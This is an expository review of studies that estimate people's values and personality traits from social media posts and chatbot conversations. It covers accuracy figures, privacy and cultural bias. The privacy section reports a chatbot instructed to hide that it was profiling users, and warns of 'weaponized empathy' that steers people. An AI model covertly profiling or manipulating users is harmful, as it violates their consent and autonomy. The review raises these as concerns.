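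One of their four similarity measures is Kendall's tau, which compares how two users rank the ten values. The values form 45 pairs. If the two users put 9 of those pairs in opposite orders, tau is 1 − 2 × 9/45, or 0.6. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1.

The labels are a weak point. The model had an F1 of 0.79 in a test where every value was equally common and the arguments and everyday situations were like those it had trained on. The team had no labelled Reddit comments to test it on, and such models can lose most of their accuracy on unfamiliar text, as the 2023 competition winner did. For training, van der Meer and colleagues also merged "supports the value" with "opposes the value", so text that attacks a value counts towards it.

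Stimulation was one of the two most frequent values in all five forums. In surveys, it usually ranks near the bottom of the ten values, while benevolence ranks first. Political arguments may be full of novelty and excitement, or the model may detect stimulation too readily. Either way, the raw counts do not measure how important each value is to users.

The researchers tested whether disagreement is linked to dissimilar profiles using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They counted a factor above 3 as evidence for a link and one below 1/3 as evidence for no link. They ran 100 tests, one for each combination of the five forums, four similarity measures and five minimum numbers of value references per profile. Most tests favoured no link. Six favoured a link, with Bayes factors of up to 17.5. Five of those six were in the Black Lives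 Matter forum, and all six required at least 10 references per profile.

Van der Meer and colleagues suggest that the link appeared in that forum because its users had the most diverse profiles. This explanation is doubtful. They measured diversity by the average tau between users, which was highest in that forum (0.343), but by their own formula a higher tau means more similar profiles.

They also collected self-reports, but from 26 paid volunteers rather than the Reddit users. The volunteers filled in a 21-item PVQ and said whether they agreed with each of 22 Reddit posts. The team then compared each volunteer's questionnaire profile with the estimated profile of the post's author. Most of these tests were inconclusive, and two supported a link, both for the same forum. The team sees the move from "no link" to "inconclusive" as a sign that estimated and self-reported profiles differ in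 nature. A simpler explanation is that each post had only 26 judgements, too few for a clear result. Because the Reddit users never filled in a questionnaire, the study gives no validity figure for their estimated profiles.

Finally, the researchers gave the profiles to a model that predicts whether a reply agrees with the post above it. The model did only marginally better than with the text alone. A plain summary of the words in each user's past posts also helped slightly, so the gain may have come from knowing what people usually talk about rather than what they value.

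The mostly negative results do not prove that the profiles were wrong, because disagreement is an indirect test of values. Two people can want the same thing and disagree about whether a policy will achieve it. When the team read individual cases, they found users who had posted too little about values to have a meaningful profile, and exchanges in which people disagreed about facts. In a few cases, the people who labelled the posts had missed sarcasm.

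### The comparison with personality

Researchers have studied personality in posts much more than values, and they have better data for it. PANDORA, a collection described in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), has about 17 million Reddit comments with personality labels. Van der Meer and colleagues hope for a similar collection for values, with texts and questionnaires from the same people. Most work on personality concerns the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

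Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, tested language models on 1,000 Facebook users who had taken a 100-item personality questionnaire. They gave the models each user's latest 200 status updates, in batches of 20, with a short prompt to rate the author from 1 to 5 on each trait. They repeated every rating three times and averaged the results. GPT-4's estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.31 on average, ranging from 0.26 for conscientiousness to 0.33 for openness. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.27. In earlier work, models trained for the task on Facebook data had averaged 0.37.

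*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study with similar results, in which ChatGPT's estimates from written text correlated with self-reports at about 0.25 to 0.40. People who know the user may do no better. Peters and Matz had a friend's ratings for 68 of the Facebook users, and these correlated with the users' own answers at 0.30 on average, though the sample is small and the friends answered only ten questions.

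Accuracy rose with the number of updates, but a large part of it was already there with the first 20. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that true differences between people have a variance of 1, that lasting differences in their topics and audiences add 4, and that the accidents of a single post add 100, which averaging over n posts reduces to 100/n. The correlation between the estimate and the truth is then

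correlation = 1 / √(1 + 4 + 100/n)

This gives 0.32 for 20 posts and 0.43 for 200. The result never exceeds 0.45, however many posts there are, because averaging does not remove habits that affect every post. The variances are invented, but a limit of this kind applies to any profile built by adding up labels.

The personality figures look much better than the 0.10 to 0.16 that the values dictionary achieved on Facebook updates. Both studies used data from myPersonality, a project whose users took psychological tests and donated their Facebook data. But their methods were very different, because GPT-4 processes sentences while the dictionary only counts words. Few comparable studies have tested language models on detecting values in posts, so nobody yet knows how much of the gap is due to the method.

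Some gap is likely to remain. A trait is a pattern in what people do, while a value is a reason for doing it, and one action can have several reasons. Someone who posts about parties every weekend is probably extraverted, but may go for pleasure, for novelty or to keep old friends. Kalimeri and colleagues also point out that social contact is easy to count, whereas moral concerns come up only on particular occasions and take many forms.

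Value weights are also relative, so estimating one requires evidence about all of a person's values, including those they never mention, whereas extraversion can be estimated on its own. In the blogs that Ponizovskiy and colleagues studied, the average stability of the scores fell from 0.52 to 0.32 after centring and adjustment for text length. Some of what is stable in a person's writing is how much they use value-laden words overall, which does not help to rank their values.

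However, Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite earlier research that found people's values to be at least as accessible to observers as their personality traits.

### Topic, audience and role

People write about what is happening, especially what seems to be going wrong. Ponizovskiy and colleagues describe a study of speeches in the Finnish parliament between 1809 and 2000, which found that references to certain values followed economic and social crises. A speaker may talk about security during a war without ranking it higher than before, and someone who has always felt safe may care deeply about security but never mention it. In van der Meer and colleagues' data, the most frequent value was security in the Brexit forum and self-direction in the Black Lives Matter forum. A person who moved from one forum to the other could seem to have changed values.

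The person being addressed also matters. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, studied this with 18 people, mostly students, who supplied 79 chat logs with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. Their system builds a separate profile of the values a person expresses in each relationship.

The system splits a chat wherever there is a gap of more than two hours. A language model, Gemma 3, rates each conversation from 1 (the person shows the opposite of the value) to 5 (the person strongly shows it). If a value does not come up, the model answers "no data". Without that option, it tended to give low ratings to values that nobody had discussed. The model also scores, from 0 to 100, how informative the conversation is overall and how clearly it shows each value. These scores set the weight of each rating in the average:

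weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × informativeness/100) × clarity/100

Suppose one conversation gets a 5 for achievement, with an informativeness of 90 and a clarity of 80. Its weight is 0.92 × 0.8, or 0.74. A brief exchange gets a 2, with an informativeness of 10 and a clarity of 30, so its weight is 0.28 × 0.3, or 0.08. The plain average is 3.5, but the weighted average is 4.7. Counting labels, as in the Reddit study, would have treated the two conversations alike.

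The profiles differed between relationships, though not sharply. Koo and colleagues set some conversations aside and used the profiles to guess which chat each came from. The guesses were right 36.8% of the time, against 23.0% by chance, and beat chance for 16 of the 18 people. Before seeing any results, participants said whether they showed more of a given value in one relationship than in another. Excluding neutral answers, their responses matched the direction the system found 71.2% of the time. The questions covered only the largest differences the system found for each person, so agreement on typical differences would probably be lower.

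The interviews help explain the differences. One participant's profile showed more power and less benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member, and he put this down to what each role required. Another scored high on achievement in a chat group devoted to speedrunning, the hobby of finishing video games as fast as possible. A third said he cared about achievement far more than his chats suggested.

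A text can also mention or display a value that its author does not hold, or does not hold in the way the words suggest. In one chat, the system interpreted a participant's effort to finish a task as concern for the group, but he said he "just wanted to get things done". Another participant got a low universalism rating because the model interpreted a joke with his mother literally. Threatening religious language in a third participant's chat turned out to be an inside joke about *The Exorcist*. Some participants also kept their serious conversations for phone calls or meetings and used chat for trivial ones.

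When a profile and a questionnaire disagree, the questionnaire may be wrong. *Value Portrait* (2025) notes that people may be unaware of their own values when they answer questions about them. In Koo and colleagues' study, one participant whose profiles contradicted his earlier answers reread the chats and decided he couldn't dispute the system's reasoning. This suggests that the profiles may have been right, but people can also accept a mistake because the explanation is fluent.

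How much people reveal also depends on the situation. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), a study of chatbot conversations, the average correlation for personality traits ranged from 0.12 to 0.44, depending on whether the chatbot tried to draw out relevant information.

Koo and colleagues hold that what someone expresses in each relationship is worth knowing in itself, not as a flawed estimate of the person's general values, and that no one profile is more authentic than the others. When the goal is to estimate a person's general values, however, the differences between relationships are a source of error. One participant suggested that the values that varied most showed how she treated different people, while the ones that stayed the same described her. Separating the two kinds of values requires text from several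 relationships, but a researcher with one person's posts from one public forum usually has text written for only one audience.

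## Estimating a person's values from conversation with a chatbot

A chatbot can ask about things people leave out of their posts. Few researchers have checked estimates of people's values from chatbot conversations against a questionnaire, so much of the evidence on what makes a conversation informative comes from personality research.

### Answering the questionnaire for someone else

The most detailed test for values is the January 2026 study by Yun and colleagues. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The minimum was eight five-minute sessions, but participants averaged 3.3 hours of chat and about 159 messages each. Day's basic instructions were to act as a curious friend and didn't mention values. However, before each session, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reviewed the earlier chats and planned what Day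 should explore, and one version of Gemini's instructions included questions about the person's core motivations, fears and values.

Participants also filled in the 57-item PVQ-RR. Gemini then answered the same 57 items for each person. Each prompt included the chat history and one item, and instructed Gemini to give a reply in the person's voice, a rating from 1 to 6, a confidence level, and evidence from the chats. Averaging and centring these ratings in the usual way gives a value profile on the same scale as the person's own.

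Two of the model's answers for one participant show how this works. For the item about always looking for different things to do, the model gave her a 6, the same score she had given herself, citing her remarks that she didn't want a boring life. For the item about never being shamed, it gave her another 6 because she had joked about being embarrassed to exist. She had given herself a 3, and said she doesn't really care what other people think of her. The model had treated a feeling of embarrassment as evidence that she values her public image. It reported 95% confidence in this wrong answer and 90% in the correct one.

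Working item by item lets a reader check the reasons for each rating, but the three items for a value are not independent evidence, because the model can base all three ratings on the same remark. The median Cronbach's alpha was 0.78 for the model's answers and 0.72 for the participants' own, but alpha measures only consistency, so the model's answers could still be wrong. The model's answers were inconsistent for power–resources, where alpha was −0.12. They distinguished between wanting the power that money brings, wanting to be rich and wanting to show off expensive things, whereas people who endorsed one of these tended to endorse the others.

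### How much the agreement figures mean

The model's ratings matched the participants' exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random from a six-point scale would match 16.7% of the time and come within one point 44.4% of the time. That baseline is too easy to beat, because most people choose 4, 5 or 6 for most items. A program that answered 5 to every item would be within one point of all those ratings, so it might get close to 63.6% without reading any chats.

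A better measure is weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a two-point miss four times as heavily as a one-point miss. The table gives it for some of the 19 values. The average kappa in the last row is calculated from the individual figures.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
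| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Security–societal | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction–thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |
| Average of all 19 | 30.1% | 63.6% | 0.25 |

Three quarters of the time, the model's rating for self-direction–thought was within one point of the person's own, but its kappa was almost zero. Nearly everyone says that thinking for themselves is important, so a model that rates everyone high will usually be close without distinguishing who cares about it more. For humility, the model was within one point less often than average, but it tracked differences between people better than for any other value.

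Yun and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about 0.58 between the model's profiles and the participants' own. They calculated it at the level of values, so it is inflated because most people rank values similarly. It is not comparable with the 0.31 that GPT-4 achieved for personality from Facebook updates, which measures how well the estimates distinguish people. The average kappa of 0.25 is closer to that kind of measure, but it probably understates the correlation somewhat, since kappa also penalises ratings that are too high or too low overall.

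These results are uncertain because the study had only 20 people. If the correlation across people for one value were 0.25, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the order of the values in the table could easily change in another sample. (The percentages for each value fit 21 people better than 20, because each value has three items and the percentages are all multiples of 1/63.) Yun and colleagues describe their figures as benchmarks rather than as a basis for statistical inference. A study of this size can show what kinds of mistakes a model makes, but it can't establish that the estimates are valid.

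One such mistake was that the model overestimated how much people valued self-direction, or independence, and underestimated how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that the model's training data caused this, but the chats may have contributed too. Young adults talking about their day almost always describe their own decisions but seldom mention customs. Only 6.3% of the topics that the researchers' software extracted from the chats were about culture, compared with 23.4% about people and 22.0% about lifestyle.

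Participants also compared two charts of their values, one based on their survey answers and one produced by the model, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) preferred the survey chart. This is a fairly weak test, since they may simply have recognised their own answers. The five who preferred the model's chart had varied reasons. One realised she had misread some survey questions, and another said she tends to pick the middle of a scale.

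In another blind test, participants rated how much answers to personal and political questions sounded like them. Rescaled to 0–100%, the ratings averaged 77% for answers a model wrote using the chats, 73% for answers it wrote using only the person's 19 survey scores, and 51% for answers based on random values. So a month of chats gave only a small advantage over the survey scores, and some of that advantage may have come from imitating how the person writes, because participants were judging style and values together.

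### Reading silence as indifference

One participant, a PhD student, gave himself a 5 for wanting his country to be secure and stable. The subject never came up in his chats, and the model gave him a 2. Its explanation, written in his voice, was that this was "not really something I think about".

A person can care about something without thinking about it during a conversation. Not mentioning it is stronger evidence that they don't care if people who do care would usually have raised it.

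Not mentioning a subject is stronger evidence that a person doesn't care about it when a question has invited the subject, though it is still far from proof. Suppose that 100 people care about national security and 100 don't, and that 80 of the first group and 90 of the second would never mention it in a month of casual chat. Of the 170 who don't mention it, 80 care, or 47%. The share was 50% before the chats, so their silence is very weak evidence. Now suppose the chatbot asks everyone what worries them about the world, and 50 of the people who care bring up national security, compared with 10 of the others. Of the 140 who still don't mention it, 50 care, or 36%.

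Centring also spreads the error to other values. If the model had rated all three societal security items 3 points too low, the average of the 57 items would fall by 0.16. After centring, societal security would be about 2.8 points too low and each of the other 18 values 0.16 too high.

The questionnaire format encourages this mistake, because the model has to give a number for every item. Koo and colleagues avoid it by giving their model a "no data" option. Their system also calculates a margin of error for each value in a profile, which is generally wider when few informative conversations support the rating. Some prompts instead treat missing information as evidence, such as one in *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) that asks a model to describe a person from their ChatGPT history and lists "omissions" among the evidence to use. But someone who uses ChatGPT mainly to fix spreadsheets will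 leave out nearly everything they care about.

A conversation can still hint at a value that nobody mentions. Another participant gave himself a 5 on the same national-security item, and the model also gave him a 5, based on his love of strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. But the model's inferences can also be far-fetched. It gave one person a 2 for wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, while he gave himself a 5. It also gave a 2 for caring about nature to someone who gave himself a 6 and thought his talk of meditation should have been a clue.

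### When the explanation changes the person's mind

The PhD student later read the model's reason for scoring his concern about national security at 2. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement.

He may have learned something about himself. He thought that people answer surveys in ways that make them feel better, and that his chats had revealed a wish to be rich. But the model had no evidence about his views on national security. It generated a fluent first-person sentence based only on the absence of the topic from his chats.

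Another participant rated herself 5 on caring for nature, and the model rated her 2. After reading its explanation, she decided that she does care but isn't doing much about it. That distinction is useful, but it doesn't make 2 the right rating, because the item measures how important nature is to her.

A user's approval is weak evidence that a profile is accurate. In the guided-chat study *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, participants rated both their chat-based and questionnaire-based personality scores about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, although the two sets of scores correlated only moderately. Researchers could measure how persuasive explanations are by altering scores at random, giving people equally fluent explanations for the altered scores, and counting how many they accept.

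*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards values with a personal focus, as measured with items from the PVQ-RR. If people fill in a questionnaire right after a conversation with a chatbot, their answers may therefore partly reflect that conversation.

### Asking compared with waiting

A chatbot learns more about people if it is instructed to. Peters and colleagues tested this in February 2024 with 566 Americans, who each sent 15 messages to a chatbot running on GPT-4 and then took a 60-item personality questionnaire. They randomly gave the chatbot one of three instructions. They also told half of the participants to have a natural conversation and the rest to use the chatbot however they liked. GPT-4 then rated each transcript three times on the Big Five traits. The table shows the correlation between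 the average ratings and the questionnaire scores, averaged over the five traits.

| What the chatbot was trying to do | Users told to converse naturally | Users free to do as they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Find out the user's personality | 0.438 | 0.448 |
| Get to know the user | 0.248 | 0.188 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.126 | 0.109 |

The chatbot's instructions had a large effect on accuracy, while what the researchers told the users made no significant difference. Because the assignment was random, the gap between about 0.44 and 0.12 is good evidence that directed questions raise accuracy. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might do better in every row.

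Part of the gain may come from people describing themselves. If a chatbot asks whether someone likes parties, the reply is close to a questionnaire answer, so it is bound to agree with the questionnaire better than a request for a recipe would. This is fine if the goal is a more pleasant replacement for the questionnaire, but it means that 0.44 doesn't measure how much people reveal unintentionally.

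Ordinary chatbot conversations contain some information about the user's personality. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained an encoder to predict their traits. Its accuracy was up to 44% above the random baseline for extraversion. A news report on the same research, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), gives an accuracy of up to 60% for traits such as agreeableness. Both figures are best results, not averages, and can't be compared directly with the correlations in the table.

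*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* took the directed approach further. Its 33 participants each had 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each Big Five trait. Each conversation began with a set question, such as "Tell me about a recent mistake you made. How did you handle it?" The model asked follow-up questions until it had enough information or the person had sent ten messages. A separate model then scored each person's 20 transcripts together. The correlations between these scores and a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion and averaged 0.46. With 33 people, a correlation of 0.46 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.69, so the study doesn't show that this design improves on the 0.44 correlation that Peters and colleagues found.

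The researchers wrote their questions to draw out behaviour, asking what people had done instead of what they would do. They preferred concrete questions ("How do you typically spend your Saturday morning?") to general ones about free time. To estimate values, a chatbot would also need to ask people for their reasons, since one action can serve several values.

*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), which examined how language models carry out 30 everyday tasks, notes that current assistants often avoid follow-up questions to spare the user effort. It suggests that assistants ask about values more actively and store the answers. A single question about national security would have given Yun and colleagues' model more information than a month without any mention of the topic.

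### More text, and more varied text

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) analysed 518 of 555 interviews with American adults. Human interviewers followed a script about recent emotional and social experiences, and many participants were dealing with illness, stress at work or other hard times. Three language models then estimated the participants' Big Five traits. The correlation was highest for conscientiousness, at 0.25, and did not exceed 0.15 for any other trait. The highest correlation for a single questionnaire item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy".

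The models' ratings were far more consistent than accurate. When the researchers repeated the ratings with another model, GPT-4o Mini, the scores from separate runs agreed very closely, so averaging repeated runs would barely help. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not improve the correlations.

Zhu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o Mini different amounts of each interview. Most correlations were below 0.06 with the shortest extract, 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They were highest with 1,000 tokens, reaching 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness. The full transcript did not improve the correlations further, and it produced the largest score errors for several traits. The model tended to rate people too high on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and more text did not fix this.

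Some text is much better than almost none, but more text of the same kind soon stops helping. Peters and Matz found a similar pattern with Facebook updates, where the first 20 provided a large part of the accuracy. An hour-long interview about a difficult period can reveal little about how sociable someone normally is.

Beyond that point, variety probably matters more than length. The 20 guided conversations covered all five traits and had much higher correlations than the interviews, which covered one broad subject. The comparison isn't clean, because the two studies used different models and participants, and Zhu and colleagues' questionnaire had only two items per trait, which limits how high a correlation can be. But Yun and colleagues' participants also noticed the problem of a narrow range of subjects in their own profiles. One said that if she kept talking about her job, the chatbot's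 impression of her would come only from her job. Another found that when the model guessed about subjects he had never discussed, it ranked technology and maths above everything else.

Coverage should matter even more for values than for traits, because each value is weighted relative to the others. If a profile already has plenty of evidence on achievement but none on tradition, one question about family customs could add much more than ten more messages about work.

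### Privacy, consent and correction

In Yun and colleagues' study, 70% of participants said that seeing AI analyse their conversations did not make them uneasy, but 85% were concerned about companies using the technology to build value profiles. One participant said that Day had seemed like a person, but had been "taking notes" in the background. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its knowledge of what someone cares about to sound supportive while steering them towards something else.

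Chatbot companies already hold much of the information needed to estimate a user's values. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 "memories", the notes about a user that ChatGPT saves for later conversations, from 80 users. The users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them, and 52% contained psychological information, such as an emotion, a goal or a belief. One memory records that the user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. A language model could easily use these notes to make a profile of the user's values.

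Removing names from chat logs gives people limited privacy protection. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) compared ChatGPT logs with search and viewing histories from 212 people in India. The chat logs were the best source for inferring age, education and voting preference, while the histories were better for gender, religion and income. The F1 score for voting preference was only 0.52, so many of the guesses were wrong, and wrong guesses can also do harm if a company acts on them.

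Users may not notice that a chatbot is profiling them. In Peters and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate chatbot was instructed never to reveal that it was assessing the user, and people found it about as natural and pleasant as the one that was only getting to know them. That is a strong reason to ask for consent before the conversation starts. But the user's consent doesn't cover the other people they mention. Participants in Yun and colleagues' study talked about a mother's politics and a roommate's habits, though neither the mother nor the roommate had consented.

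Yun and colleagues argue that a system should show people what it infers about their values, limit what it collects and let them withdraw permission. ChatGPT users can already review, change or delete their saved memories, but the system creates most of them unprompted, so users have to know to look for them.

People can correct their value profiles best when they can see the evidence. Koo and colleagues' system links each profile to the conversations behind it. One participant was surprised by her high score for self-direction with her boss until she reread the chats and saw how much freedom he gave her. Others used the links to reject mistakes. People can't check a score shown on its own, and an explanation without the original messages may persuade them without helping them check it.

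The order also matters, because if the PhD student had seen the model's 2 before answering the questionnaire, he might not have answered 5. Yun and colleagues suggest asking users for their own view first, then showing them the reasons for and against an inference and how uncertain it is. A system should also keep the user's original answer when they change it. The corrected profile may serve the user better, but it is no longer an independent test of the model because the model's inference influenced it.

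## Cultural and language bias

Researchers built most of the methods described so far with texts and readers from the United States or Europe. These methods may misjudge people from elsewhere. The errors can come from the list of values, the texts, the readers who label them, the translation, the language model, or the questionnaire used as the standard.

### Whether one list of values fits everyone

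Schwartz looked for values that people in every society would recognise. Epstein and colleagues report that his original ten came from a survey of 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, and the refined 19 from 6,059 people in 10 countries. According to Kiesel and colleagues, researchers have since replicated the scheme in more than 200 samples from 80 countries. This is strong evidence that the values relate to one another in much the same way around the world.

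Surveys across many countries are weaker evidence that Schwartz's list is complete. Respondents rate only the items researchers give them, so a value missing from the questionnaire can't appear in the results, however many countries take part. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) matches a set of Chinese social values with Schwartz's. Freedom, equality and justice each have a direct counterpart. Harmony is spread over tradition, universalism and benevolence, and prosperity has no counterpart. Software limited to Schwartz's list would have to ignore an appeal to national prosperity or label it as a different value, much as an argument about a national deficit was placed under personal security in the crowdworkers' scheme.

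Adding a category doesn't always help. The 2023 competition added objectivity, which Schwartz and his co-authors had left out because seeking the truth correlated with values on all sides of the circle. Kiesel and colleagues report that in the competition, BERT did considerably worse on objectivity than a program that flagged every argument. Prosperity might cause similar trouble, since people can want a rich country for security, power or the welfare of the poor.

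Moral foundations theory is also meant to apply everywhere. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) reviews the evidence. In a study of 25 populations, support for care and equality was fairly even, but support for authority, loyalty and purity differed greatly. Another study found that Mormon and Muslim participants treated religious norms as moral matters, while Jewish participants did not. Hindu participants did not separate moral from non-moral matters in the same way. Schwartz's scheme partly avoids this problem because a goal doesn't have to be moral to count as a value.

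It is hard to compare countries without a common list of values, because scores on different lists don't mean the same thing. Researchers describing a single community have less reason to leave out a value that its members often invoke.

### American arguments and unfamiliar texts

In the 2022 collection, 95% of the arguments came from the United States. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues enlarged the collection partly for that reason, but about 79% of the arguments in the 2023 version are still on 71 assigned topics that are common in American debate.

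The 2023 competition therefore included two extra tests. One used 279 arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic sermons, letters and sayings attributed to Ali ibn Abi Talib. The other used 80 arguments from 12 *New York Times* articles about the coronavirus, vaccination and epidemics.

| Test arguments | Best macro-F1 | BERT | Flagging every value | Arguments with more than one value |
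|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.26 | About 90% |
| Nahj al-Balagha | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 33% |
| *New York Times* | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 41% |

The score falls from 0.56 on American debates to 0.40 on an Islamic text, but cultural difference may not be the reason. The *New York Times* score is lower still, although the newspaper is American and its articles needed no translation, so something other than culture can evidently lower the score at least as much.

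Rarer values partly explain the lower F1 scores on the two extra tests. Most arguments in these tests have only one value or none, so even an equally good detector would score lower. The best system's lead over a program that flags every value was 0.30 on the main set and nearly as large, 0.27, on the Nahj al-Balagha.

The teams also had no training examples from either source, and the Nahj al-Balagha differs from the main set in form as well as culture. It offers moral advice, so the researchers had to work out the conclusions themselves. They took 181 premises word for word, distilled another 121 from the text, and rephrased a few to oppose the conclusion. They worked from a Farsi translation of the Arabic and translated the arguments into English. Any effect of culture is hard to separate from the effects of these other differences.

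Even a high score would not have ruled out cultural bias. Crowdworkers labelled these arguments by the same procedure as the American ones, so the test measures how well software reproduces their judgements. For example, the argument about helping the poor opposes secret giving because open giving encourages others, and the crowdworkers labelled it only as benevolence and universalism. A reader who knows the religion might also see a duty of faith and add the label "tradition", but software that did the same would lose points.

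The collection also has 100 arguments from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Teams could use them only while developing their systems, so the competition has no test score for Chinese arguments. Kiesel and colleagues attribute Balikas's improvement from extra training data to these 100 arguments, but he had added nearly 1,900. The organisers' two papers differ on whether people or software translated the Zhihu texts.

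Newer collections start from texts in other languages, but they can still favour what existing models recognise. Two language models selected the texts for the Russian test in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, and the researchers discarded texts on which the models disagreed. The models agreed on 55% of the texts that one of them had labelled with tradition, but on only 20% of those it had labelled with self-direction. If Russian writers express a value in a way that these models tend to miss, the selection would have excluded many of the relevant texts. The test also has no matching English set, so the results can't show whether models do worse in Russian.

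### Nine languages and nine teams of readers

The 2024 collection of news and manifestos covers nine languages, each with its own team of scholars. The table shows each team's agreement before its leader settled disputes, and the share of sentences assigned at least one value afterward.

| Language | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Sentences with a value |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 0.696 | 61.5% |
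| French | 0.685 | 30.4% |
| Italian | 0.610 | 63.2% |
| Hebrew | 0.557 | 85.9% |
| Bulgarian | 0.495 | 64.1% |
| Turkish | 0.463 | 47.3% |
| Dutch | 0.411 | 36.6% |
| English | 0.409 | 30.6% |
| German | 0.367 | 53.3% |

Annotators assigned a value to Hebrew sentences nearly three times as often as to French ones. Some of this difference could be real. The texts date from 2019 to 2023, when politics in Israel may have given writers more occasion to mention security or power. But the Hebrew team marked every one of the 19 values except hedonism more often than the French team did. If the writers only had different priorities, some values should be more common in Hebrew and others in French. Higher rates for almost every value suggest that the Hebrew team marked fainter references, or that its texts had longer or more political sentences.

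One way to adjust for this is to divide each value's frequency by the total for all 19 values, which gives its share of the team's labels.

| Value | Share of sentences, Hebrew | Share of sentences, French | Share of labels, Hebrew | Share of labels, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security–societal | 17.0% | 6.5% | 18% | 19% |
| Power–dominance | 12.2% | 2.4% | 13% | 7% |
| Universalism–nature | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2% | 6% |

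The large gap in societal security disappears. Dominance remains about twice as prominent in Hebrew, and nature is more than twice as prominent in French. These two gaps are more likely to reflect real differences between the texts, although one team may still have understood "dominance" more broadly than the other.

The published labels can't show whether the teams judged texts by different standards, because each team labelled only its own language. But the team leaders met the organisers regularly to discuss problems, which should have kept their standards similar. Having two teams label the same texts, or bilingual scholars label both teams' texts, would check for differences directly.

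High agreement within a team doesn't prove that its labels are comparable with another team's. The French and English teams marked values in almost the same share of sentences, yet agreement was 0.685 in the French team and 0.409 in the English team. The French team may have had clearer texts, or a leader who taught them firmer conventions. Low agreement, as in the German team, gives software trained on the labels less consistent examples to learn from.

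Software can also learn an annotation team's habits. The system that won in 2024 has a separate output layer for each language, so it can easily learn that Hebrew sentences are usually labeled with a value and French ones usually aren't. This may explain part of the advantage of multilingual systems over those that use English translations. If such a detector were used to compare Israeli and French newspapers, the results would repeat the difference between the two annotation teams, whether or not the newspapers really differed that way.

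Readers' stereotypes about who holds which values may also introduce bias. *Value Portrait* had people rate how similar texts from ValueNet and another labelled collection were to their own thoughts, and compared the ratings with their questionnaire scores. The pattern matched the original label for only 5% of the ValueNet texts. The researchers attribute most of the mismatch to annotators' biases and stereotypes, but a mismatch could also occur when the label is correct. Nearly everyone agrees with a remark about helping one's family, so agreeing with it does not distinguish people who give benevolence more weight.

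### What translation preserves

Yeste and Rosso note that only about 14% of the sentences in the "English" version of the 2024 collection were originally in English. The rest are machine translations from the other eight languages. Most English-language results on this collection, including theirs, are therefore based on translated text.

Good translation seems to preserve most of the information a classifier uses. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, used a Claude model to translate about 50,000 Reddit and Twitter posts from English into Polish, for around $200. The posts already had labels for the five moral foundations. He trained the same kind of classifier on each version, and the Polish one's AUROC was typically only 0.01 to 0.02 lower. Slang, vulgarity and dialect caused the most trouble, so the loss may be larger for groups whose writing is furthest from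 the standard language.

The Polish posts kept the labels that annotators had given the English originals, so a classifier trained on them learns to find in Polish what those annotators found in English. Polish readers would have to label the posts to show whether they see the same moral concerns. Skórski's approach also misses ways of expressing a value that appear in Polish posts but not in English ones.

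Single words are harder to translate than whole posts because a translator has no context for choosing between meanings. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) translated an English dictionary of moral words into five languages and then back into English as a check. The average similarity scores ranged from 0.81 for Hindi to 0.68 for Arabic. Spanish scored 0.76, below Hindi and Russian, so a language's closeness to English doesn't reliably predict how well such a dictionary will translate. A study that counts translated words could therefore find less moral language in Arabic texts only because its Arabic dictionary is poorer.

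### Do models see the values they favour?

Language models favour some values over others when they answer questions about themselves. *Value Portrait* had 44 models rate how closely answers to everyday questions matched their own thoughts. Most models gave the highest ratings to answers associated with benevolence, security and self-direction, and low ratings to those associated with tradition, power and achievement.

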